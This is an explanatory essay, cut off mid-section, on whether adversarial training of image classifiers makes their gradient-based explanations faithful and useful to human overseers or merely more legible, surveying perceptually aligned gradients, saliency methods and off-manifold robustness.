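# Does adversarial robustness make neural networks easier to oversee, or only easier to look at?

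## Adversarial training, explanations and what an overseer needs

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers first pursued it for security, so that a network that reads road signs, for example, would not change its answer because a few pixels had shifted. As a side effect, training for robustness makes the pictures that researchers compute to explain a network's decisions look more like what a person sees in the image.

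This may not help anyone oversee the network. An overseer has to decide whether to rely on a network's outputs, like an engineer checking a classifier before release or a doctor looking at a flagged scan. They want to find the cases where the network is wrong, or right for a bad reason. Recognizable pictures may come from an internal structure that the overseer can read and rely on, or they may only match what people expected to see.

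### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. People could not see the difference, but the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label.

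Their explanation is simple arithmetic. Networks are built largely from weighted sums. Take a sum over $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, and nudge every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. The total moves by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, a thousand inputs move the sum by 1, and a hundred thousand move it by 100. No single change is visible, but they all push the same way. To find the right direction for a whole network, the attacker computes the input gradient, meaning the derivative of the network's output or loss with respect to each input value. (The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is.) The "fast gradient sign" attack then takes one step:

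$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

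In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the data. The set $S$ contains the changes the attacker may make, usually all those up to a size $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, in a stated norm. An $\ell_\infty$ bound limits the change to each pixel, while an $\ell_2$ bound limits the length of the whole change.

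Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, a repeated version of the one-step attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes a small step of size $\alpha$ that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back into it. After a few steps, the trainer updates the weights on the altered image as though it were ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the attack took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 255. This training protects the network only against changes inside $S$, and only to the extent that the attack finds the worst ones. Restarting the attack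 from 100,000 random points on a few images kept producing similar losses, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it does find them.

Networks trained this way, called robust networks, are usually less accurate on unaltered images than standard ones. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 architecture scored 95.2% on unaltered images after standard training. The robust version scored 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Later training methods have done much better, but some loss of accuracy on unaltered images remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from a public leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found mean gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget. About half of those comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one; with exact matches only, the mean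 gaps are 4.0 to 14.0 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the collection classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. Accuracy under attack may not have much room to improve. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) predicted that it would plateau near 90%, and estimated that people level off there too, because some attacks alter an image until its old label no longer fits.

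Adversarial training may lower accuracy partly because of the data themselves. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with one strong feature, which agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that each barely correlate with it. Averaged together, the weak features give almost perfect accuracy. But an attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its small average lean toward the correct label can make them all point to the wrong one. The paper proves that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The strong feature is called a *robust feature* because it predicts the label and small input changes cannot turn it against that label, while the weak ones are *non-robust features*. Adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, which lowers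 its accuracy. The hope about explanations also comes from this change, since people mostly cannot see the patterns the network stops using.

### Explanations that use the same gradient

The most common explanations of image classifiers also start from the input gradient, so adversarial training, which acts directly on that gradient, could affect them. These explanations are attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. An attribution drawn as an image is called a saliency map.

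In the simplest version, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, one takes the network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$, differentiates it with respect to the image, and keeps the largest absolute value across the three color channels $k$ of each pixel $(i,j)$:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

The gradient measures how sharply the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. It can be zero even for an input that fully determines the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore zero,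 so it attributes none of the output to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

It measures each input value's share of the change in the output $F$ between the baseline and the image, and the shares sum exactly to that change. In the one-input example, the formula correctly gives 1. But the scores depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and always scores zero, even if the network recognized a black ball by its color.

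SmoothGrad deals with a different trouble, the speckle in raw gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, added random noise to the image $n$ times and averaged the gradient maps $M_c$ that resulted:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

The result measures the average sensitivity of the class score in a neighborhood of the image, where $\sigma$ sets its width. Smilkov and colleagues got their clearest maps with noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little gain beyond 50 samples. The maps look much cleaner, although the network has not changed. They admitted that one cannot know in advance whether the speckle reflects how the network classifies. They had no ground truth, so they compared the maps by eye.

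### Legible, faithful, useful for oversight

People can judge by eye whether an explanation is *legible*, meaning that they find it recognizable and convincing, whether or not it is accurate. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the network's output depends on or how the network computes it. It is *useful for oversight* if it helps a person predict, detect or correct faults in the network's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished the first two, using the word "plausibility" for legibility. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of that prediction. They suggested that this may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

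An explanation can be legible, faithful or useful without being all three. Suppose a network tells ferries from barges by the color of the water, and the display software outlines the largest object in the picture. The crisp outline of a hull is legible but not faithful, because the network relied on the water. Now suppose a map correctly marks a dog's ears as the region that decides the breed, and marks them just as clearly when the network gets the breed wrong. The map is faithful, but it doesn't help a reviewer find the wrong answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case of usefulness without faithfulness. Their imaginary system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model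 decided.

Experiments also show a gap between being faithful and being useful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 user study, had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from explanations whose correctness the researchers controlled. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Their ratings of themselves tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) studied language models that sort patients by urgency. It compared four ways of using a model's internal representations to correct missed emergencies, on 400 cases that physicians had judged, and concluded that the methods could not correct the errors even though the representations were near-perfect.

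The usefulness of an explanation therefore needs to be tested separately, with people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) proposes asking them to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, identify the cause of an error, and propose a fix. The first two tasks require a comparison with people who get no explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly ties the value of an explanation to decisions, such as when to trust or override a model's output.

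### The dispute over faithfulness

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three properties to measure. Researchers cannot rely on people to judge it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They use indirect tests instead. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, sorted the published formulas by what they check. Some check whether the explanation can reproduce the model's outputs, and others check whether it misses features that matter or includes features that do not.

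Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two such tests are sufficiency, which checks whether keeping only the highlighted features preserves the score, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether deleting them lowers it. For example, a model might score how negative a review is by adding 0.6 if it contains "dreadful" or "awful" and 0.4 if it contains "refund". A review with all three words scores 1.0. Highlighting "dreadful" does better on sufficiency than highlighting "refund", because "dreadful" alone keeps 0.6 and "refund" alone keeps 0.4. It does worse on comprehensiveness, because deleting "dreadful" changes nothing while "awful" is still there, but deleting "refund" lowers the score by 0.4. Both tests work properly, but they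 check different claims, and highlighting a word doesn't specify which claim is meant. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement is incomplete, and that the right test depends on what someone will use the explanation for. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

The choice of faithfulness test matters a good deal for robust networks. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some existing tests assume similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. That standard favors robust networks, since Subhash and colleagues cite a proof that robust models give more stable explanations. But an explanation can be stable and still wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere, so they would grade how faithful a method is for a given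 model, task or kind of input instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. That seems right, and a comparison of robust and standard networks should therefore report how faithful the explanations are for each, and on which test.

### From robustness to oversight

The case that robustness helps an overseer runs through five premises:

1. Robust networks give more human-like explanations than standard networks do.
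2. The difference comes from how the network behaves and not from the method of display.
3. The explanations report what the network uses.
4. The network's internal structure is simpler to recover.
5. An overseer therefore catches more faults.

The second premise needs separate support because SmoothGrad can make a map more legible without changing the network. The fourth concerns the network's internals, meaning its individual features and the circuits that compute with them. It could hold even if saliency maps were worthless, and faithful maps wouldn't guarantee that the internals are easy to understand. The triage study suggests that the fifth does not follow logically from the other four.

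People who think robustness makes networks easier to oversee take the pictures as a sign of a real change in what the network uses. In their view, a standard network relies on faint patterns that no person would notice, so an accurate map of what it uses looks like noise. Adversarial training removes those patterns, and the ones that remain are closer to what people use. Tsipras and colleagues made a similar argument, and as early as 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues described the weights of an adversarially trained network as more "localized and interpretable". In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) thought that the property would ease some concerns about trust in deep learning, "if this property were to be confirmed".

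The skeptical answer is that adversarially trained networks are only easier to look at. Viewers like a saliency map that resembles the object, whether or not the object determined the output, and an overseer most needs help when the network departs from human expectations. Training with a small perturbation budget also rules out only faint cues, so a robust network can still rely on a strong one, such as the color of the water around a ferry. On this view, adversarial training may even do harm if it makes people more confident in explanations without giving them a better way to check them.

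Even if all five premises hold, adversarial training gives the overseer a different network rather than a clearer view of the original. The robust network's error rate on ordinary inputs is typically several percentage points higher, so its errors would have to be enough easier to catch to make up for the extra ones.

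## What looks more human in robust networks

The first of the five premises says that robust networks give more human-like explanations than standard ones. Researchers usually describe the evidence with one phrase, "perceptually aligned gradients", but Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, pointed out that different papers mean different things by it. They separated three effects:

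- The input gradients of a robust network highlight the parts of an image that are relevant to its class.
- Changing an image step by step along the gradient of a class score produces a picture that looks like that class.
- SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image, look sharper than the raw gradients of a standard network.

A gradient map concerns one input, so it might help an overseer understand why a network flagged a particular scan. A synthesized image shows what would raise the score for a whole class, which may be nothing like what raised it for that scan. For all three effects, most of the evidence consists of pictures that the researchers judged themselves.

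### Gradients that pick out the object

Tsipras and colleagues first showed the gradient maps, comparing the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, and a version of ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs) with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". To display the gradients for the photographs, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest. The standard networks' gradients look like static, while the object's edges are visible in the robust networks' gradients. They processed both sets of gradients the same way, so the display method can't explain the contrast. This also gives the second premise some support. But they compared the gradients by eye and called their experiments "only exploratory".

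Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had already seen something similar without adversarial training. They added a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big\|_2^2$$

When the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is small, a tiny change to the image cannot change the loss much. Training penalizes large gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Tsipras and colleagues, the penalized networks had more human-aligned gradients. On digits and characters, adversarial examples aimed at a given class also came to resemble that class.

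Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a test with human participants, which was unusual for this early work. Participants rated the penalized networks' mistakes on adversarial images as more legitimate than other networks' mistakes, so people other than the researchers also see the effect. However, they judged altered images rather than gradient maps, so the test supports the second effect on the list more than the first.

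### Pictures made by following the gradient

An ordinary attack keeps the change to an image too small to see. Tsipras and colleagues allowed much larger changes than those used in training. With a standard network, the result still looks like the original photograph with noise on top, while with a robust network it often looks like an example of another class. They again judged the pictures by eye.

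Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a way of making images. They took a ResNet-50, a common image-classification architecture, and trained it adversarially. To make a picture of class $y$, they drew a blurry random starting image $x_0$ from a normal distribution fitted to that class, then searched near it for the image with the lowest loss for $y$:

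$$x = \arg\min_{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x', y)$$

On ImageNet, the search could move up to 40 from its starting point in the $\ell_2$ norm, while adversarial training allowed only 3. Following the gradients can therefore produce recognizable images far outside the region that training covered. With small variations, the same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution photographs and turned sketches into realistic-looking animals.

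Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly chosen samples from their robust classifier and scored them by machine, but reported no test with people. On ImageNet, the samples had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is higher when another trained classifier labels the images confidently. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 7.4 to the robust classifier's 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the two measures disagree because their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks too, so the classifier behind the Inception Score may be overconfident about them.

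The network that made these pictures classified only 45% of ImageNet images correctly. An overseer could look at its convincing picture of a class without realizing how often the network misclassifies images.

One of the failures would have been more useful to an overseer. Santurkar and colleagues trained a network only to tell horses from zebras, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and its attempts to turn zebras into horses looked wrong in a way that exposed a bad cue. The network appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky. The failure also shows that adversarial training does not guarantee sensible-looking images. Santurkar and colleagues blamed the failure on an overly simple task and expected richer datasets to solve the problem.

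The same group looked inside the network in Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They studied the representation $R(x)$, the list of activations in the layer just before the output. Starting from a source image $x_1$, they searched for a change that would make its representation match that of a target image $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \big\|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

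A source image can be altered step by step to make a network's internal representation of it match that of a different target image. With a standard network, this is easy and the result tends to look almost the same as the source, so two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly identical representations. With a robust network, the result looks like the target, even when the target's class was not in the training data.

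Engstrom and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, but they also measured how close the search could get to the target's representation while staying within a given distance of the source image. A small change to the image was enough to bring the standard network's representation close to the target's. The robust network's representation stayed far from the target's until the allowed change was much larger than the training budget. This measurement doesn't rely on visual judgment, and it rules out the simplest deflationary explanation, that training only flattened the network's responses within the budget.

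Engstrom and colleagues also used the gradient for feature visualization, synthesizing an image that strongly activates one chosen unit of the representation. For standard networks, researchers usually have to add rules that favor natural-looking images, such as randomly shifting the image during the search, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the network and which from the rules. The robust network needed no such rules. The same unit produced the same pattern, such as stripes, from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated the unit most also contained that pattern. Engstrom and colleagues again judged the images themselves, so it takes controlled tests to show whether other people understand such units better.

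### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad seems out of place on the list, because it is a way of drawing maps and needs no robust network. The link is a short calculation. Define a smoothed network whose output is the average of the original network's outputs over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

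$$\nabla_x \hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla_x f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so a SmoothGrad map is the plain gradient map of the smoothed network. If someone deploys the original network, the cleaner map describes a different function from the one making the decisions.

The smoothed network can also be deployed itself, a defense called randomized smoothing, which mathematically guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether smoothed networks also produce recognizable pictures. They smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs, estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies, and repeated the synthesis experiments. The pictures resembled the target classes,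 so the effect does not depend on adversarial training. However, they often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthesized "solar dish" contained several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues also varied the noise. More noise makes a smoothed network more robust but less accurate. At higher noise levels, the search tended to produce one whole object, while at lower levels it scattered pieces of the object around the image. They judged this by eye, and they chose the quantity to maximize partly because it gave more compelling pictures than the usual loss. That choice is reasonable for a demonstration, but it makes the pictures weaker evidence of how human-like the network is.

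### Segmentation and vision-language models

Most of these experiments used convolutional classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-aligned Gradients* (2022) tested networks that label every pixel, blanking out part of a photograph and using the network's gradient to fill it in. Two adversarially trained networks usually painted plausible colors and shapes, such as the missing rudder of an airliner, while a standard network filled the gap with fine-grained patterns. The robust networks failed on faces and could not give a car matching headlights. The results, again judged by eye, were less realistic than those Santurkar and colleagues got from a classifier. This was surprising because labels for every pixel carry more information, but limited computing power had cut the training short.

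One network in this comparison combined a robust backbone, the part that extracts features, with ordinary training on the segmentation task. Under attack, it labeled 68.4% of pixels correctly, compared with 20.5% for the standard network and 80.4% and 74.5% for the two fully adversarially trained ones. Its gradients still could not fill in the gaps convincingly, so a network can gain a good deal of measured robustness without producing human-like pictures.

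Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, extended the work to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They tested a convolutional version and versions built on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They made CLIP robust by adversarial fine-tuning with a budget of 4/255. Then, for both robust and ordinary CLIP, they started from a gray image and changed it until its representation matched that of a chosen photograph. To the eye, robust CLIP produced a recognizable version of the photograph, while ordinary CLIP produced noise.

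In the NIGHTS dataset, people look at a reference image and choose which of two others is more like it. One version of ordinary CLIP matched the human choice 85.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its robust counterparts reached about 91%. The other CLIP models improved by a similar amount. DINO, an image model that learns without captions, improved only slightly, from 90.2% to 90.9%.

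These are the most direct human data on newer models, and they favor robust networks. They show that robust networks group images more as people do, which would make human-like gradients less surprising. But nobody in NIGHTS looked at an explanation, so the data do not show that anyone reads the gradients better. A network can also learn to match human similarity judgments without becoming robust. When Croce and colleagues trained the ordinary CLIP model on NIGHTS itself, its agreement with people rose to 94.8%, nearly level with the robust versions, but fell to 0.5% under attack.

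### The same look at a small budget

If human-like gradients measured robustness, they should become more human-like as the training budget grows. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) compares a standard network with four networks of the same architecture, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different budget. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly, with all budgets on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

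| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack with budget 4 | Attack with budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

Judged by eye, the gradients of all four adversarially trained networks matched the image well, including those of the network trained with a budget of 1. Large attacks on these networks made images of cats look like dogs and images of frogs look like deer, as Tsipras and colleagues had seen with more robust networks. But under the strongest attack in the table, the budget-1 network was about a tenth as accurate as the budget-8 network.

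The budget-1 network is somewhat robust. It gets a third of the images right under an attack four times larger than any it trained on, while the standard network gets almost none right. The look of the gradient maps does seem to distinguish a little robustness from none, but we can't tell by eye how much robustness there is. An overseer who sees a clean gradient map therefore can't conclude that the network has stopped using non-robust features. The budget-1 network's maps don't show that it still depends heavily on features that a budget-8 attack can exploit.

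Someone who wants the legible maps gives up almost nothing here, since the budget-1 network is as accurate on unaltered images as the standard one. This weakens the objection that an overseer has to accept extra errors to get better explanations. *MAGIC* (2022) similarly synthesizes images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which has a low training budget and keeps its high accuracy.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on human judgment. They used networks trained on bird photographs to draw a box around the bird, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. The standard network succeeded on 60.37% of images. Adversarial training raised this to 77.93% at the smallest of three budgets, but the larger budgets gave smaller improvements, with success rates of 74.55% and 69.93%.

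Two other findings suggest a closer link. Kaur and colleagues' pictures became more coherent as they added noise. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients. The networks became significantly more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness. This doesn't contradict the small-budget result, because a network with aligned gradients can be somewhat robust but still much less robust than another network whose gradients look equally good.

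Automated measurements may detect differences that people miss. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extracted the edges from an image and from the network's input gradient, then scored how well the two sets matched. They tested 38 systems, from ordinary classifiers to large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. With ten unlabeled images at a time, the score ranked about 84% of pairs of comparable networks in the same order as actual attacks did, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement dropped substantially when they shuffled the positions of the gradient values, so the information is in the spatial pattern.

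Alignment measured this way tracks robustness, though it ranks about one pair of models in six wrongly. Agreement was only 73% among the five large vision-language models, which gave just ten pairs to rank. Wang and colleagues did not test people, and a score based on edges rises as much when a gradient follows the background as when it follows the object. They recommend the score as a quick first screen, followed by attacks or formal proofs where a network needs a fuller check.

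## Why the gradients of robust networks resemble the data

Tsipras and colleagues drew the gradients of standard and robust networks in the same way, so the display did not create the difference between them, and the second premise passes its simplest test. We still need to find out what adversarial training changes in the network. A robust network may have stopped reacting to changes that never occur in real images, or stopped using faint patterns that do predict the label. Training may also favor gradients that line up with the image, or that are close to zero at most pixels. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they matter differently to an overseer. The speckle in a standard network's gradient map is correct information if it shows patterns that the network relies on, but if it shows only useless sensitivity, nobody loses anything when it disappears.

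### Changes that natural images never make

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a list chosen at random almost always looks like static. Natural images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a shift in the light, stay on the manifold and produce another plausible photograph. Most small changes leave the manifold and produce images that no camera would take. The training data contain no examples of these changes, so ordinary training doesn't determine how the network responds to them.

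An example with two pixels shows the effect on a gradient map. Suppose pixel 2 is black, with value 0, in every image, and a linear model computes

$$f(x) = 1\cdot x_1 + 3\cdot x_2$$

On real images the second term is always zero, so the weight of 3 never affects an answer. Training never corrects it either, because each update to that weight is proportional to pixel 2's value. But the gradient is $(1, 3)$, and pixel 2 accounts for $9/(1+9)$, or 90%, of its squared length, so the map is brightest at a pixel that has never affected a prediction. An attacker who can change pixel 2 moves the output three times as far as with the same change to pixel 1.

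We can now add a penalty on the squared gradient, $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two weights. Cutting $w_2$ from 3 to 0 reduces the penalty by $9\lambda$ and leaves every prediction on real images unchanged. Cutting $w_1$ also reduces the penalty, but it worsens the fit to the data. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to 0 and shrinks $w_1$ from 1 only until any further cut would worsen the fit more than it reduced the penalty. The map now shows only pixel 1, and the network is as accurate as before.

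Small nonlinear networks behave similarly. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that ordinary training on data confined to a flat subspace leaves a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger this gradient is. A large gradient suggests that a small change could alter the output, but does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists.

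### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues turned this idea into an explanation of perceptually aligned gradients. Near a photograph $x$, the directions in which natural images vary form a flat space, the tangent space. Let $P_x$ be the projection onto it. Any random change $u$ then has an off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}} = (I - P_x)u$. They call a network $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

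$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho_1$$

When $\rho_1$ is small, the off-manifold part of a random change contributes little to the network's response. A second definition concerns the gradient. A network has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

$$\frac{\big\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\big\|^2}{\big\|\nabla f(x)\big\|^2} \le \rho_2$$

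The left-hand side is the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios become equal as the random changes shrink toward zero. For a tiny change $u$, $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f(x)\cdot u$. If $u$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average square of that product is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. If the noise is only off-manifold, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the average is $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of that part. Dividing the off-manifold average by the full average cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second ratio. In the two-pixel model, both ratios are 0.9 before the penalty and 0 after it.

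The proof is short because the two definitions are nearly restatements of each other. It provides a way to check the gradients without looking at them, by changing some images and comparing the outputs, but it doesn't explain why robust training should make either ratio small.

To explain why training reduces the off-manifold part, Srinivas and colleagues split the gradient penalty in two. The on- and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the whole:

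$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{L + \lambda\big\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\big\|^2}_{\text{on-manifold}} + \underbrace{\lambda\big\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\big\|^2}_{\text{off-manifold}}\Big]$$

A classifier has to respond to on-manifold changes, since some of them turn a cat into a dog. Reducing the on-manifold gradient therefore raises the classification loss $L$, whereas reducing the off-manifold gradient does not. The penalty applies equally to all directions, so it mainly shrinks the off-manifold gradient. This argument is exact for linear models, because a penalty on the weights keeps them within the span of the training images. Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous version for deep networks.

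If a small gradient is what matters, penalizing the gradient directly should make it at least as interpretable as adversarial training does. Ross and Doshi-Velez judged gradients by eye and found them only slightly more interpretable in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones, but much more interpretable in networks trained with the penalty.

Some later work takes the explanation as established, including *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), which cites it as the reason robust networks have gradients that follow natural variation. The theorem covers the step from off-manifold robustness to such gradients, but the claim that adversarial training makes a deep network off-manifold robust rests on experiments.

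### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues ran those experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They estimated the tangent space at each photograph with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs it. The code had 128 numbers, so 128 of the 3,072 directions counted as on-manifold. They then made random changes of equal size on and off the manifold and measured how far the outputs moved. They trained networks at increasing strengths with a gradient penalty, with random noise and with adversarial training. All three methods led through the same three regimes:

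| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Starts above the on-manifold response, then falls | Roughly constant | High | Not human-like |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below the on-manifold response | Roughly constant | High | Most human-like |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Less human-like again |

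The split penalty predicts this order. Training first removes the sensitivity that doesn't contribute to accuracy, and accuracy drops once training starts to remove the rest.

For the last column, Srinivas and colleagues compared each network's gradient with the output of a different kind of model. A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise from them. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is its cleaned-up version of an image with noise level $\sigma$, then

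$$\nabla_x \log p(x,\sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

This quantity, called the score, is the direction of change that makes the image more typical of the data. They used LPIPS to measure how similar the gradient looked to the score. LPIPS compares two pictures through the activations of an image classifier and matches human judgments of similarity well. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. On ImageNet, it rose with robustness across a set of already trained robust networks. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, where they also trained excessively robust networks, it rose and then fell among the most robust ones.

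These results are better evidence than researchers' own judgments of pictures, because the diffusion model learned the data independently of the classifiers. The peak also fits Aggarwal and colleagues' results on bird photographs, where the smallest of three training budgets gave the best boxes around the bird. However, the score covers the whole picture, including the background, so similarity to it shows that a gradient resembles the data, but not that it picks out the parts relevant to the class.

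Kim, Seo and Jeon had reached a similar conclusion in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) by estimating how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They trained a generative model on each of three datasets, used it to find a natural-looking counterpart for every adversarial example, and measured the distance between the two. Attacks on robust networks produced examples closer to the manifold than attacks on standard networks did, and allowing larger perturbations during training brought them closer still. They conjectured that a standard network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. A small network trained on two clusters of points in the plane behaved this way.

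### What the best possible classifier would highlight

To connect the manifold with relevance to the class, Srinivas and colleagues turned to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that somebody with perfect knowledge of how the data arise would build. For class $i$ its gradient is

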